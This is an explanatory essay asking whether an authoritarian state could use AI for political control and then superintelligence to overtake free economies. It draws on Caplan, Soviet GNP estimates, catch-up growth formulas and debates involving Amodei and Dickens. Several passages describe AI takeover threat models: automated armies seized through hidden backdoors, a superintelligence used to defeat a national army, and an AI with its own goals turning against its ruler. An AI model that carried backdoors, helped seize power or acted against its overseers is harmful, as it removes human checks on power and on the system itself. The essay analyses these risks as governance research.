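# Could an authoritarian state use AI to overcome its economic weakness against free societies?

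## What the question is and why freedom was expected to win

Authoritarian states have usually produced less than free ones, and during the Cold War many people in the West expected that difference to decide the contest between the two. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a reason to reconsider that expectation. The question is whether an authoritarian government with a weaker economy could use AI to secure its rule at home, then build or obtain a far more powerful AI that serves its purposes, and so come to dominate the world economy. Most of the evidence concerns China, but the question applies to any country, including a free one that becomes authoritarian.

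### The terms

An authoritarian regime is a government that voters cannot remove in a free election and that restricts what people may say and which groups they may form. Someone who tries to start an independent trade union under such a regime risks arrest. A totalitarian regime also tries to control private life and belief. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) takes a list of its features from the historian Richard Pipes: an all-embracing official ideology, a single party under a leader, police terror, party control of the media and the armed forces, and central command of the economy. Many authoritarian regimes today lack several of these features.

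A free society is a country with competitive elections, civil liberties, and courts and firms that do not take orders from the ruler. For example, a builder can sue the city over an unpaid bill and win, and the local paper can report on the case.

The V-Dem project, which measures democracy around the world, sorts countries into liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies, as University of Technology Sydney's *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (2026) explains. V-Dem estimates that 74 percent of the world's people now live in autocracies and 7 percent in liberal democracies, according to Democracy Without Borders. Countries move between the groups. V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) puts American democracy back at its 1965 level. The legislature's power to constrain the president fell by a third in a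 single year, although the electoral parts of the system remain stable. Freedom House, an American organisation with its own ratings, has given the United States its lowest score ever but still counts it as free, according to L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index*. Still, of the 87 countries that Freedom House rated free in 2005, 76 stayed free throughout the next two decades.

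Pre-superintelligent AI ranges from today's systems to roughly human-level ones. It is useful for surveillance, persuasion, policing and administration, but not far better than the best humans in every field. Examples include software that transcribes a phone company's calls and flags those in which people plan a protest, and a chatbot that answers questions about a tax return.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, including research and strategy. The world chess champion already has no chance against the best chess programs. A superintelligence would have the same advantage over people in drug design, military planning and running a company.

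An AI is aligned to an operator if it reliably pursues what that person or group wants, whether or not that is good for anyone else. A travel assistant asked for the cheapest flight is aligned to its user if it books that flight rather than the one that pays the best commission. The term implies no moral approval, so an AI that faithfully compiles lists of a dictator's critics is aligned to the dictator.

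### The older expectation

The older expectation was that repression reduces a country's output, and therefore its power. The output a country loses through authoritarian rule is its economic handicap. George Shultz, then US Secretary of State, gave his explanation of this handicap in *The Shape, Scope, and Consequences of the Age of Information*, an address he delivered in Paris in early 1986. He argued that new technology depends on individuals who take risks. Americans had set up more than 666,000 companies in the previous year, and some 50,000 of them failed, which he counted as a sign of health.

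Rulers of closed societies could not allow that kind of initiative, because the tools of the new economy could also spread forbidden ideas. Most of these governments already kept photocopiers locked up. Shultz doubted that better information technology would come from countries where "the pen is regarded as an instrument of subversion". Their rulers therefore had to loosen control or fall farther behind the West. He also warned, but only in one sentence, that others might use the new technologies for repression.

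Shultz gave this speech as a serving politician during the Cold War, and events have only partly borne it out. The Soviet Union loosened control and then collapsed. But China, whose reforms he called "a fascinating test", opened its economy and grew much richer while keeping one-party rule. The choice was less stark than he presented it, and economists still dispute how much democracy adds to growth.

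### Caplan's totalitarian dilemma

Caplan used a similar idea to argue about how long a regime can last. In a 2005 post on Econlib, an economics site, he previewed his chapter on totalitarianism and asked whether the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. Soviet leaders killed far fewer of their own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives.

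According to the summary of the chapter in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, these regimes ended when foreign armies defeated them or when new leaders relaxed them after the dictator had gone. It does not list popular revolt as a cause. Caplan thinks a government willing to kill enough people can usually stay in power. In a 2010 Econlib post, he wrote of Gorbachev's generation of Soviet leaders that "as tyrants go, they were wimps".

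The dilemma follows in five steps.

1. Dictators die. A regime outlives its founder only if the next leaders are as willing to repress as the founder was.
2. Those leaders rise through the party, the army and the ministries. If they learn there how people live in richer and freer countries, they begin to doubt the system and can see an alternative to it.
3. The regime could keep them loyal by cutting the country off.
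4. A country that cuts itself off loses foreign science, machinery and ideas. As long as free rivals exist, it falls dangerously far behind them.
5. The regime must therefore expose its future leaders to the outside world and risk their loyalty, or shut them in and grow weak.

In this argument, free rivals threaten a totalitarian regime in two ways. Comparison with them demoralises the successors, and they can exploit the poverty that isolation would bring. If every government were totalitarian, or if a single totalitarian government ruled the world, a closed economy would still be poor, but nobody would be left to exploit its poverty. That is why Caplan named movement toward world government as the great political danger.

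He wrote on Econlib that the great technological danger is anything that helps to solve the problem of succession, such as a drug that kept a dictator alive for centuries. 80,000 Hours, a group that advises people on careers and ranks the world's problems, adds better lie detection, which a regime could use to screen out officials who are not true believers. A longer article by 80,000 Hours describes a more radical possibility, in which the regime would need no human successor because an AI would control the army and the surveillance system, with instructions to keep pursuing the dictator's goals after the dictator died. Engineers could use error correction, the technique that keeps digital files intact, to stop those goals from drifting.

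Step 2 is the weak point. Caplan himself offers another reason why successors soften in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*. Revolutions bring bloodthirsty true believers to the top, he argues, while a settled regime attracts cautious careerists, who vastly outnumber the believers after two generations. If that is the main cause, neither keeping officials ignorant of the outside world nor the disappearance of free rivals would save the regime, because the careerists would rise anyway. Only a technology that screened or replaced the successors would help. A handful of twentieth-century regimes is too little evidence to tell the two explanations apart.

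### The Soviet Union against the United States

In 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that by 1970 or earlier his country would lead the world in both total output and output per person, but it never came close. James Noren's *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy* reviews four decades of American estimates. In 1984 the CIA estimated that Soviet gross national product (GNP, the value of what a country's residents produce in a year) had been 49 percent of the American figure in 1960 and 55 percent in 1983. Soviet consumption per person in 1983 was a third of the American level. The agency described its GNP ratios as an upper bound, mainly because it could not fully allow for the poor quality of Soviet goods. Noren thinks realistic corrections would not take a ratio of 50 percent below 40. Charles Wolf, an economist at the RAND Corporation who commented on the paper, put the ratio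 at 30 percent at most.

On Noren's account, the steady fall in growth led Soviet leaders to hold back military spending and finally drove Mikhail Gorbachev to reform. The reforms were partial and broke the planning system before markets could replace it, while looser censorship let people voice discontent they had kept to themselves. The country also had bad luck, with energy prices falling after 1985, the Chernobyl reactor exploding in 1986 and an earthquake striking Armenia in 1988. The economic historian Mark Harrison (2017), in *The Soviet Economy, 1917-1991*, comes closer to Caplan, and writes that the end came when new leaders "lost the will to power at any price". The two accounts are compatible. The weak economy brought the regime down indirectly, by giving the leaders a reason to relax control, and they were not ruthless enough to restore it.

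However, the gap with the United States is a poor measure of the handicap, because Russia was already far behind America before the communists took power. Russian output per person was at the world average in 1913, and Harrison finds it there again in 2008. For much of the Cold War it was 40 to 50 percent above that average. The Soviet Union also suffered from central planning, which an authoritarian ruler can do without.

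### Output per person, total output and directable output

Arguments about economic strength often slide between three different quantities. Output per person is the best rough guide to living standards. Total output is output per person multiplied by population, so a country with a quarter of America's output per person and four times its people has an economy of the same size. Directable output is the part of the total that a ruler can put into one project:

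directable output = output per person × population × share the ruler can direct

The Soviet Union ranked very differently on output per person, total output and military spending. The CIA (1966) estimated that Soviet output per person in 1964 was 38 percent of the American level. Its total output was considerably less than half of America's. But the Soviet Union later moved ahead in military spending, and the CIA estimated that its programmes cost $235 billion in 1983, compared with $204 billion for American ones. The Soviet Union was spending about 14 percent of its GNP on defence and the United States 7 percent. If American GNP is 100 and Soviet GNP is 55, Soviet defence spending is 7.7 and American defence spending is 7.0.

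Wolf's lower figures give nearly the same result. He thought that the Soviet economy was at most 30 percent the size of the American one and that the military took closer to 25 percent of it, which puts Soviet military spending at about 7.5 percent of the American economy. The dispute over the size of the Soviet economy is therefore mostly about what share of it went to the military. The choice of prices affects the comparison somewhat more. Noren reports that from 1973 to 1987, Soviet military activity exceeded American by 21 percent when analysts priced both in dollars and by 7 percent when they used roubles.

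Harrison concludes that permanent mobilisation let the Soviet Union "punch above its economic weight for half a century". It overtook the United States around 1970 on the index of national capability that he uses. That index overstates Soviet strength because it adds up population, urban population, steel, energy use, soldiers and military spending, which are the things the Soviet economy existed to produce. He adds that a small country could not have done the same, however hard its rulers mobilised it, since a state's power depends on the size of its economy multiplied by the share its rulers can direct.

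Directing resources to a project does not guarantee success, either. Caplan, writing on Econlib, grants that communist regimes often reached world-class standards in the fields they cared about, such as the military, the secret police and space. The Soviet Union did less well in computer chips. A 1986 CIA paper that Noren cites put it eight or nine years behind in advanced integrated circuits, and estimated that the lag might have been 18 or 19 years without Western equipment, most of it acquired illicitly. Even a high-priority programme needed the outside world, so Caplan's dilemma applied within a single industry too.

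The output a state can direct matters most when it is trying to build a particular AI system, because a ruler can concentrate money, engineers and electricity on a single project. Dominating the world economy depends on total output. A regime might manage to build the system and still be much too poor to dominate, unless the system itself raised how much the country could produce.

### Two stages of AI

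The question therefore involves two levels of AI. The lower level is AI good enough for control, which need not make the country any richer. The AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe, quoted by 80,000 Hours, lists tools that could make totalitarian rule robust: advanced lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons, and sensors and digital records that cover nearly everything people do. Pre-superintelligent AI might be enough for much of this. It would ease the loyalty side of Caplan's dilemma, because a regime that could spot wavering officials early could more safely let its officials study abroad and deal with foreigners.

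The higher level is AI that can run an economy by doing the inventing, managing and investing that Shultz thought required free people. Its most advanced form is superintelligence. AI at this level would address the economic side of the dilemma, because a government whose machines did the research would lose little by silencing its researchers. A regime that had AI only for control would still be poorer than its rivals, as the Soviet Union was, but its rulers would have less reason to fear their own successors and more time to obtain the higher level.

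## The argument that a poorer regime could overtake

A dictator might escape Caplan's dilemma by using the two levels of AI one after the other. Taken to its conclusion, this argument implies that a poorer regime could overtake the free societies and dominate the world economy.

### The six steps

1. AI makes political control cheap and removes the main threats to the ruler. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police officers and clerks, any of whom might refuse an order or join a plot. Software can find the plotters early, and machines can later take over the jobs.
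2. A ruler who no longer fears a coup or a revolt can spend a large share of the country's output on AI for many years. No voter, court or union can stop the programme.
3. The regime obtains superintelligence before its rivals, or soon enough after them. It can build the system or steal it.
4. The superintelligence is aligned to the ruler. It works for the regime, and it neither disobeys nor takes power for itself.
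5. Machines now do the research, the management and most of the physical work. Output no longer depends on people who are free to criticise and to start companies, so the old economic handicap stops mattering.
6. The regime's economy outgrows its rivals' until it produces most of the world's output.

The argument does not require authoritarian rule to be efficient. The regime can keep promoting flatterers and jailing good engineers, as long as the waste does not prevent it from getting superintelligence.

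The argument that AI could make political control cheaper starts from the fact that officials limit what any ruler can do. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, said in an interview with Selcuk Gultasli (*Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*) that if a president today ordered mass surveillance of doubtful legality, officials would question the order and delay carrying it out. Engineers, he said, could build AI workers for "complete obedience". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that dictatorships could become more stable if AI that followed the dictator's commands performed the key functions of the state. But it also warns that someone could take over an automated army through a hidden backdoor, an insider's instructions or a cyberattack, without having to win over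 thousands of soldiers. AI could therefore protect a ruler from popular uprisings and army revolts while making the few people who maintain the system more dangerous to the ruler.

An authoritarian state can build without public consent, which matters because AI needs large, visible construction projects. Davidson notes that American communities are already pushing back against new data centres. He also worries that democracies would lose more time than a ruler who consults nobody, because they consult more people before they decide. If AI made events move ten times faster, a decision that took one day would set a government back as much as a ten-day delay does now. Davidson thinks democracies could make up much of the difference by using AI to advise ministers and to negotiate between governments.

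A regime that is behind in research can still obtain the technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that the Chinese Communist Party has "a clear path to being competitive" once it takes the prospect of human-level AI seriously, unless American laboratories greatly improve their security. He thinks authoritarian governments could use superintelligence to conquer the world and to gain total control over their own people. Davidson, however, told Gultasli that China is not currently the strongest in the race.

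The six steps depend only on a modest version of the claim that the handicap disappears. In this version, an authoritarian economy is still run somewhat worse than a free one, but AI-driven growth is so fast that the difference hardly matters. In a bolder version, AI removes the handicap itself. Wei Dai argued for this in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, saying that a country that puts all its productive resources under a single obedient AI would out-compete countries that refuse to.

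A country that starts out rich and free could also follow this path. Someone who used obedient AI to seize power there would begin with the strongest economy, so the calculations about catching up would not apply.

### How long catching up would take

Suppose that the free rival starts with output Y_F and the regime with a smaller output Y_A, and that they grow at continuous rates r_F and r_A. An economy growing at rate r is e^(r × t) times its original size after t years. The regime draws level when

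Y_A × e^(r_A × t) = Y_F × e^(r_F × t)

Taking logarithms and solving for t gives the catch-up time:

t = ln(Y_F / Y_A) / (r_A − r_F)

The numerator is the size of the gap and the denominator is the difference in growth rates. Because of the logarithm, each tripling of the ratio between the two outputs adds the same amount of time.

If a rival produces 100 and grows 3 percent a year, a regime that produces 60 and doubles its output every year catches up in about nine months. The regime's output relative to its rival's grows by a factor of 2/1.03 each year, and it must grow by a factor of 100/60 to reach parity. That takes ln(100/60) / ln(2/1.03), or 0.77 years. A regime that starts at 20 needs about 2.4 years.

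The assumption of yearly doubling comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), in which Damon Binder argues that standard data on American industry imply that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the mental work humans do.) But a regime that has just obtained superintelligence still has human workers and ordinary factories, and it must build the robots before it can grow at that rate. The nine months therefore begin when the fast growth begins, which could be years after the AI is ready.

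Growth might also be much slower. Davidson expects growth to accelerate, but concedes in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that most economists do not think AGI would speed it up significantly. If the regime grew 30 percent a year, it would need a little over two years to catch up from 60 and about seven from 20. At 5 percent a year, which some countries have managed for long periods without AI, it would need about 27 years from 60 and 84 from 20. That is long enough for the rival to adopt what the regime is doing, or for the regime to fall.

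Matching a rival's output is also far short of dominating it. To produce ten times as much as its rival, the regime would have to double its output every year for a little over four years if it started at 60, or nearly six if it started at 20, while the rival grew at 3 percent a year. The gap is also larger if the rival in the formula is the rest of the world rather than a single country.

### What a head start is worth

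A free society that watched a dictatorship double its output in a year would try to do the same. Suppose it succeeds after L years, and both economies then double yearly. Two economies that grow at the same exponential rate keep the same relative size, as Forethought points out, so the regime can catch up only during the delay. It overtakes only if L is longer than the catch-up time t; otherwise it becomes much richer but stays behind.

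The table shows the regime's output for different delays, measured when both economies start doubling every year. The rival's output at that moment is set at 100.

| Delay before the rival grows as fast | Regime that started at 60 | Regime that started at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 84 | 28 |
| 1 year | 117 | 39 |
| 2 years | 226 | 75 |
| 3 years | 439 | 146 |
| 5 years | 1,656 | 552 |

The catch-up time can be read as the head start in fast growth that a regime needs to offset its smaller economy. On these assumptions, a regime with 60 percent of its rival's output needs nine months, and one with 20 percent needs 29 months. Being three times as rich at the start shortens the head start needed by only 20 months. If the free society instead gets the fast growth two years before the regime does, a regime that began at 60 percent falls to 16 percent.

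Once growth this fast is possible, reaching superintelligence first can easily outweigh differences in wealth that took generations to build up. A weaker economy matters mainly because it affects who gets there first, and that effect could be large. Before superintelligence exists, the ordinary economy has to pay for the chips, electricity and engineers. A regime with an output of 60 that puts 5 percent into AI spends 3, while a rival with an output of 100 that puts in 2 percent spends 2. A regime with an output of 20 would have to put in 10 percent to match that rival. The poorer the country, the more its ruler must rely on the power to direct resources, on theft, or on a rival that does not try very hard.

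In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the possibility that authoritarian governments could lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance. If both sides had equally good AI, but planning rules and lawsuits slowed construction in the free society, its economy might double every 15 months and the regime's every 12. The regime would then catch up in about 3.7 years if its economy started at 60% of the free society's size, and in about 11.6 years if it started at 20%. A small but lasting difference in building speed could have the same effect as a head start, though the free society would have years to change its rules.

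The simple formula also leaves out two opposing effects. If the growth rate kept rising, an early lead would widen, while technological diffusion, the spread of a technology through trade, copying or theft, would shorten the delay. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the first country with superintelligence could also use force to stop every other AI programme and make its dominance permanent. L would then be infinite, and even a very poor regime would eventually overtake.

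### Who has argued for parts of it

The neuroscientist Nicholas Wright made an early case for the first half of the argument in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018. He argued that AI gives large, advanced countries a plausible way to make their citizens rich without giving up control over them.

He described several ways this could work. Censors could let through the information that engineers and traders need while blocking political discussion. Governments could combine phone data with tax returns, medical records and bank statements to predict who is likely to dissent. People who knew about the predictions would start to act like model citizens, and some would come to believe what they acted out. Planners could also respond to consumers quickly and in detail, unlike the slow, uniform planning systems of the past.

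Wright set aside AI that exceeds human intelligence, including who would build it and whom it would obey. He foresaw a long contest between two social systems, but he did not forecast that the authoritarian one would outgrow the other or promise that digital authoritarianism would work. He thought a plausible model would be enough to start the contest, because governments that believed in it would feel no pressure to liberalise, and a failing attempt could still last a long time. He also saw that selective censorship would "inevitably reveal the outside world" to the people living under it, which brings back the loyalty half of Caplan's dilemma. In Wright's account, the regime manages this exposure through close surveillance, but nobody knows how well that would work on the officials who carry it out.

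*The Super-Scary Theory of the 21st Century*, published in late 2020 on the economics writer Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, begins with the historian Paul Kennedy's account of great powers, in which countries that are better at marshalling economic resources displace the others. Smith adds that the strength that matters has changed with technology, from tax collection in the seventeenth century to manufacturing in the nineteenth, and that in the twenty-first it might be stability. Social media make protests easy to organise everywhere, so rivalry between great powers could become a contest of endurance, which a state would win by controlling the internet. AI would then let authoritarian governments watch their people more closely than Stalin could.

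Smith stressed that he does not believe this theory, though he does not fully disbelieve it either, and he called it "a warning, not a prediction". When he reposted the essay on Noahpinion three years later, he was just as worried. He left open whether a society under constant surveillance would be productive, listless, or more determined to rebel. He also noted that the political scientist Henry Farrell doubts that AI as we know it is powerful enough for this kind of control.

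Smith's theory doesn't involve superintelligence or sudden growth, but it adds a way for free societies to lose ground through their own disorder, which the six steps lack. In the formula, disorder lowers r_F. On its own, the effect is slow. If unrest stopped a free society's growth completely while the regime grew 5 percent a year, the regime would still need more than ten years to catch up from 60 percent of the free society's level, and 33 years from 20 percent. Disorder could do more harm by delaying the free society's AI programme at a time when a few months matter.

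Stephen Clare's profile of stable totalitarianism for 80,000 Hours comes closer to making the whole argument. He writes that a totalitarian regime could ruin humanity's long-term future only if it emerged, then dominated at least a large part of the world, and then entrenched itself indefinitely. He explains how AI could counter outside enemies, resistance at home and the problem of succession. A state with much better AI than its rivals could conquer them or get its way by threats alone. It could then monitor technical progress everywhere and attack anyone who began to build up power.

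In Clare's account, domination comes through military force or control of a powerful government, and economic growth plays a supporting part. He does not explain how a country with a weaker economy would get the better AI. He mostly assumes that alignment will succeed, though he remarks in general terms that a would-be eternal dictator would face technical challenges. His argument also covers a longer period than the six steps. A regime that dominated the world economy for thirty years and then collapsed would have overtaken its rivals without becoming entrenched.

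Moritz von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), a review of research on why democracies arose and lasted, gives the fullest treatment of the economic half of the argument. He attributes their spread largely to the needs of elites, who gave people the vote because they wanted willing soldiers, taxpayers and educated workers. In his account, democracies then held an "evolutionary advantage" over autocracies in economic growth, war and processing information.

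Von Knebel thinks automation could erode all of these advantages. If AI systems do most of the innovating, he sees no obvious reason why democracies would be better at it. Automated weapons reduce the value of motivated soldiers. He thinks the information advantage is the most likely to vanish, because AI could let a central authority process the volume of data that overwhelmed Soviet planners. A government that does not care about privacy might even gain from having all the data in one place.

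But if the free society's advantage disappears, a regime that starts behind grows at the same rate as its rival and stays behind. To overtake, it needs a head start or faster growth, and von Knebel develops neither possibility. He mentions that a first mover in AI might be able to slow its competitors, but he does not examine a race to superintelligence or ask whether the winner's AI would obey. His main subject is how democracies might decay from within once elites no longer need most of their citizens. This is more relevant to whether the United States would still be a free society when AI growth began than to whether China could overtake it. He warns that democracy is too recent for the evidence to support firm generalisations.

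### The published probabilities

Caplan's 2008 chapter, which 80,000 Hours quotes at length, gives the best-known estimate, a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He lowers the figure to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years, and raises it to 25 percent if only one country remains. If cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality becomes available, his estimate is 3 percent if parents keep the freedom to choose and 10 percent under extensive government regulation.

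The number of countries has a large effect because, in his dilemma, independent rivals make isolation dangerous. If a regime could use AI to outgrow or disarm its rivals, they might remain formally independent but no longer put any pressure on it. His 0.1 percent would then be too low.

Clare estimates the chance of permanent entrenchment over roughly the next century by multiplying three probabilities. He gives a 25 percent chance that future technologies, above all AI, will make it technically possible, a 25 percent chance that some leader or group will try to use them for it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt will succeed, which includes gaining a decisive advantage over rivals. The last figure is low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist. The product is about 0.3 percent, or 1 in 330. Clare says he is quite uncertain about every factor and invites readers to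 use their own. Raising only the chance of success from 5 to 25 percent would bring the total to 1.6 percent.

Spread evenly over ten centuries, Caplan's 5 percent is about half a percent per century. That is close to Clare's figure, but the agreement means little because the two estimates cover different outcomes. Caplan estimated the chance of a single world government that lasts at least a thousand years, while Clare counts several other routes, including the collapse of a democracy into permanent dictatorship.

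David Althaus, who has written on the risks from malevolent leaders, objected that Clare's estimate, then about 1 in 30,000, was too low. The estimate is now roughly 90 times higher, and 80,000 Hours says it has updated the article in response to feedback. Part of the objection still applies to the new number. Clare expects most countries to resist a totalitarian superpower, but Althaus replied that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s and as Russia, China, Iran and North Korea seem to do now. He agreed that one regime is very unlikely to control the whole future, but he worried that a totalitarian or fanatical regime could keep a sizeable part of it and cause immense suffering there. He thought the chance of that might exceed 1 percent.

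These estimates are all personal judgements about very long-lasting regimes, and none measures the chance that a poorer authoritarian state overtakes free ones economically. That chance could be higher, because a state could overtake others without lasting forever, governing the world or even being totalitarian. It could also be lower, because some of the routes the estimates include begin inside rich democracies.

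If each of the six steps had an 80 percent chance of holding, given the steps before it, there would be a 26 percent chance that all six held. At 50 percent each, the chance would be less than 2 percent. The regime's chance of overtaking could be higher, because it may not need every step. A ruler who is already secure does not need AI to become so, and one who can steal a finished system does not need years of heavy spending. The later steps are harder to skip, because a regime that never gets superintelligence, or cannot control it, has no obvious way to catch up quickly.

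### What has to be true

The argument depends on these assumptions:

- The economic handicap is small enough for a realistic head start to cover it, and it does not keep the regime from the frontier of AI in the first place.
- AI lowers the cost of political control by more than the control itself costs in money and lost output.
- With enough AI, an economy that takes orders from a ruler can grow about as fast as one made up of free firms.
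- A poorer regime can build, buy or steal superintelligence before its rivals or very soon after them.
- The superintelligence does what the ruler wants.
- The lead lasts longer than the catch-up time, and rivals cannot end it by copying the technology, by trading among themselves or by force.

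## Two opposing views: free societies stay ahead, or the starting regime does not matter

Some critics of the six-step argument expect free societies to build superintelligence first and use it to stay ahead. Others think the contest between regimes matters little, because whoever controls a superintelligence can escape every check on power, even in a country with a long history of freedom.

### The case for open institutions

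The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib give the broadest defence of free societies in *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026). They define liberalism as a market economy with a democratic government, and argue that it copes with economic upheaval better than its critics expect. Their main example is Marx, who saw employers pushing down wages and accumulating capital, and predicted a crisis. Instead, wages rose far above the level of his day and political power spread. Voters got a welfare state, and firms created occupations that no one had foreseen. Goldstein and Salib expect similar responses to carry free societies through the arrival of AI, though they think the institutions may need radical changes.

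Goldstein and Salib argue that markets reveal knowledge that people cannot put into words. A commuter may not know what a quieter train is worth to her until she has to choose between two tickets. A planner with powerful AI could process far more data than Soviet officials, but they doubt that such a planner could learn these things without offering people real choices at real prices. Competitors also replace firms that stop innovating.

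This casts doubt on step 5, in which machines make the old economic handicap irrelevant, but it applies mainly to a regime that abolishes markets. A ruler can ban opposition parties and still keep prices, private firms and competition, as China's rulers have largely done. Against that kind of regime, the arguments for democracy matter more than the arguments for markets.

One of these concerns public goods, such as roads, schools and basic research, which benefit everyone. Suppose a government has $1 billion to spend. A ruler who depends on 1,000 generals and officials can give each of them $1 million. A government that needs the support of 5 million voters could give each only $200, so it does better to build something worth more than $200 to every voter. On this account, democracies invest more in what makes a whole country productive. But a dictator wants powerful AI for his own security,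 just as Soviet leaders wanted missiles. The theory therefore gives stronger reason to expect poor schools in a dictatorship than poor AI laboratories.

Democracies can also correct their mistakes, because voters only need to notice that things are going badly to remove the government, even if they do not know which policy is best. Goldstein and Salib think this will matter more in the future, when nobody will know in advance which policies work and a long-lived dictator could keep a bad one for centuries. But elections come years apart, so if a regime with 60 percent of its rival's output needs a head start of only nine months, voters might not be able to correct a mistake in time.

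Goldstein and Salib are unsure how AI would affect political control. AI could help a state find plotters, but new technology could also give ordinary citizens cheap, powerful weapons. An AI with its own goals might also conflict with the ruler it was supposed to protect. They add that no institution in history has had uncontested military and economic dominance, and they see no obvious path to it if AGI emerges in liberal democracies. This argument does not cover the case in which an authoritarian state develops AGI first.

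### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that he saw no strong reason to believe AI would favour democracy by itself, since it seemed likely to improve propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats rely on. He thought democracies would have to act deliberately to secure an advantage over autocracies.

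He called his plan an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would protect its own supply of chips, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its lead, even a temporary one, to achieve military superiority. It would also offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its aims, much as the United States offered civilian nuclear technology under the Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the offer than competing.

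Amodei also hoped that a democratic lead could reverse step 1, in which AI makes political control easy. Repressive governments survive partly because citizens do not know how many others share their discontent. If democracies had the best AI, they might be able to provide information and AI services that dictators could not block or monitor. These services could give every dissident a better adviser than Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia.

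By January 2026 Amodei was writing more about the danger. Like Davidson, he argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that machines would carry out orders that people would refuse. He described swarms of armed drones that could follow every citizen, and AI companions that could shape a person's opinions over years. China worried him most because it combines strong AI, an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. Since each generation of AI can help build the next, whoever is in the lead might also pull steadily further ahead.

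Amodei therefore wants democracies to break the chain at step 3 by keeping an authoritarian state from getting superintelligence first. He thinks refusing to sell chips and chip-making tools to China may be the most important measure. He estimates that China is several years behind the United States in mass-producing advanced chips, and that the decisive period will very likely fall within those years.

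He accepts much of the rest of the chain, but he fears conquest more than being overtaken economically. He is "somewhat skeptical" that AI could run an economy without market prices, and he has suggested that AI might bring growth of 10 to 20 percent a year. If a regime grew 20 percent a year and its rival 3 percent, the regime would catch up in a little over three years if it started at 60 percent of the rival's output, and in more than ten if it started at 20 percent. A drone army or a successful cyberattack could decide the contest long before then.

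In *The Race to What*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better AI model does not amount to military domination, which also depends on factories, energy, engineers and allies. Bauschard also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. The physicist Max Tegmark goes further in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calling the strategy contrary to American national security. Amodei also has a commercial interest, because chip restrictions hold back his company's Chinese competitors.

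Amodei's position has continued to change. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that measures such as transparency laws and export controls were "not enough", and that September he called for slower development. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), takes his main message to be that working with China would buy time for safety, but objects that Chinese leaders are unlikely to negotiate with someone who calls their country a "grave danger". A harder problem is that a joint slowdown fits the coalition strategy only if it preserves the democracies' lead, and China would have little reason to agree to that unless it feared the technology itself.

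### Who controls the winner's superintelligence

Even if the United States won the AI race and kept control of its AI, it would matter which Americans controlled it. Michael Dickens (2026) argues in *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* that superintelligence (ASI) would probably produce a global dictatorship whether a totalitarian state or a democracy built it.

Dickens argues that liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no individual can do too much damage. In his example, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence, and the head of the programme decides to seize power. The president orders the army to capture the data centres, but the superintelligence defeats the army. Congress orders the agency to hand over the system, and the agency refuses. After that, liberal democracy survives only if the person in control allows it. Dickens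 chose DARPA arbitrarily, and the same could happen with a company or a president.

In this scenario the AI does what its controller wants, so successfully aligning it does not help. Dickens also assumes that a superintelligence could defeat any army. He takes this assumption from writers who argue that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could defeat humanity.

The scenario also threatens dictators. If the head of a Chinese programme decided to seize power, the ruler could not rely on the army either. Step 4 therefore requires an AI that obeys the ruler in particular, rather than the officials and engineers who operate it.

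One reader who replied to Dickens expected a messier outcome in which more of democracy survived. American military superiority did not produce stable governments in Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq, and nuclear weapons did not lead to totalitarian rule. Members of organisations also often leak information, defect or commit sabotage when their leaders grab power illegitimately.

These precedents are weaker than they seem, because a bomb cannot collect taxes or arrest anyone, and the United States needed loyal people to govern Afghanistan. A superintelligence could supply administrators and police as well as weapons, and it could replace many of the insiders who might defect. The reader's stronger objection is that dozens of serious developers in rival countries are working on AI at once, and Dickens's scenario requires one system to outmatch all the others before they can respond.

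### The two exceptions

Dickens allows two ways liberal democracy might survive. In the first, AI improves slowly. This would help only if many people shared control of AI at every stage and each new generation were too weak to overpower all the copies of the previous one.

A rough calculation shows how demanding these conditions are. Suppose one group has a share c of the world's compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI. It uses a new generation that is k times as effective per chip as the old one, which everyone else still uses. If strength simply adds up, the group can overpower everyone else combined when

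k × c > 1 − c

which is the same as

c > 1 / (1 + k)

A large enough jump in capability can let one group prevail even when AI is widely distributed. If the new generation is 1.5 times as effective as the old one, the group needs more than 40 percent of the world's compute. The threshold falls to 25 percent at 3 times and about 9 percent at 10 times. Real conflicts are less tidy. Defence may be easier than attack, which would raise the threshold, but the others might also fail to unite, which would lower it.

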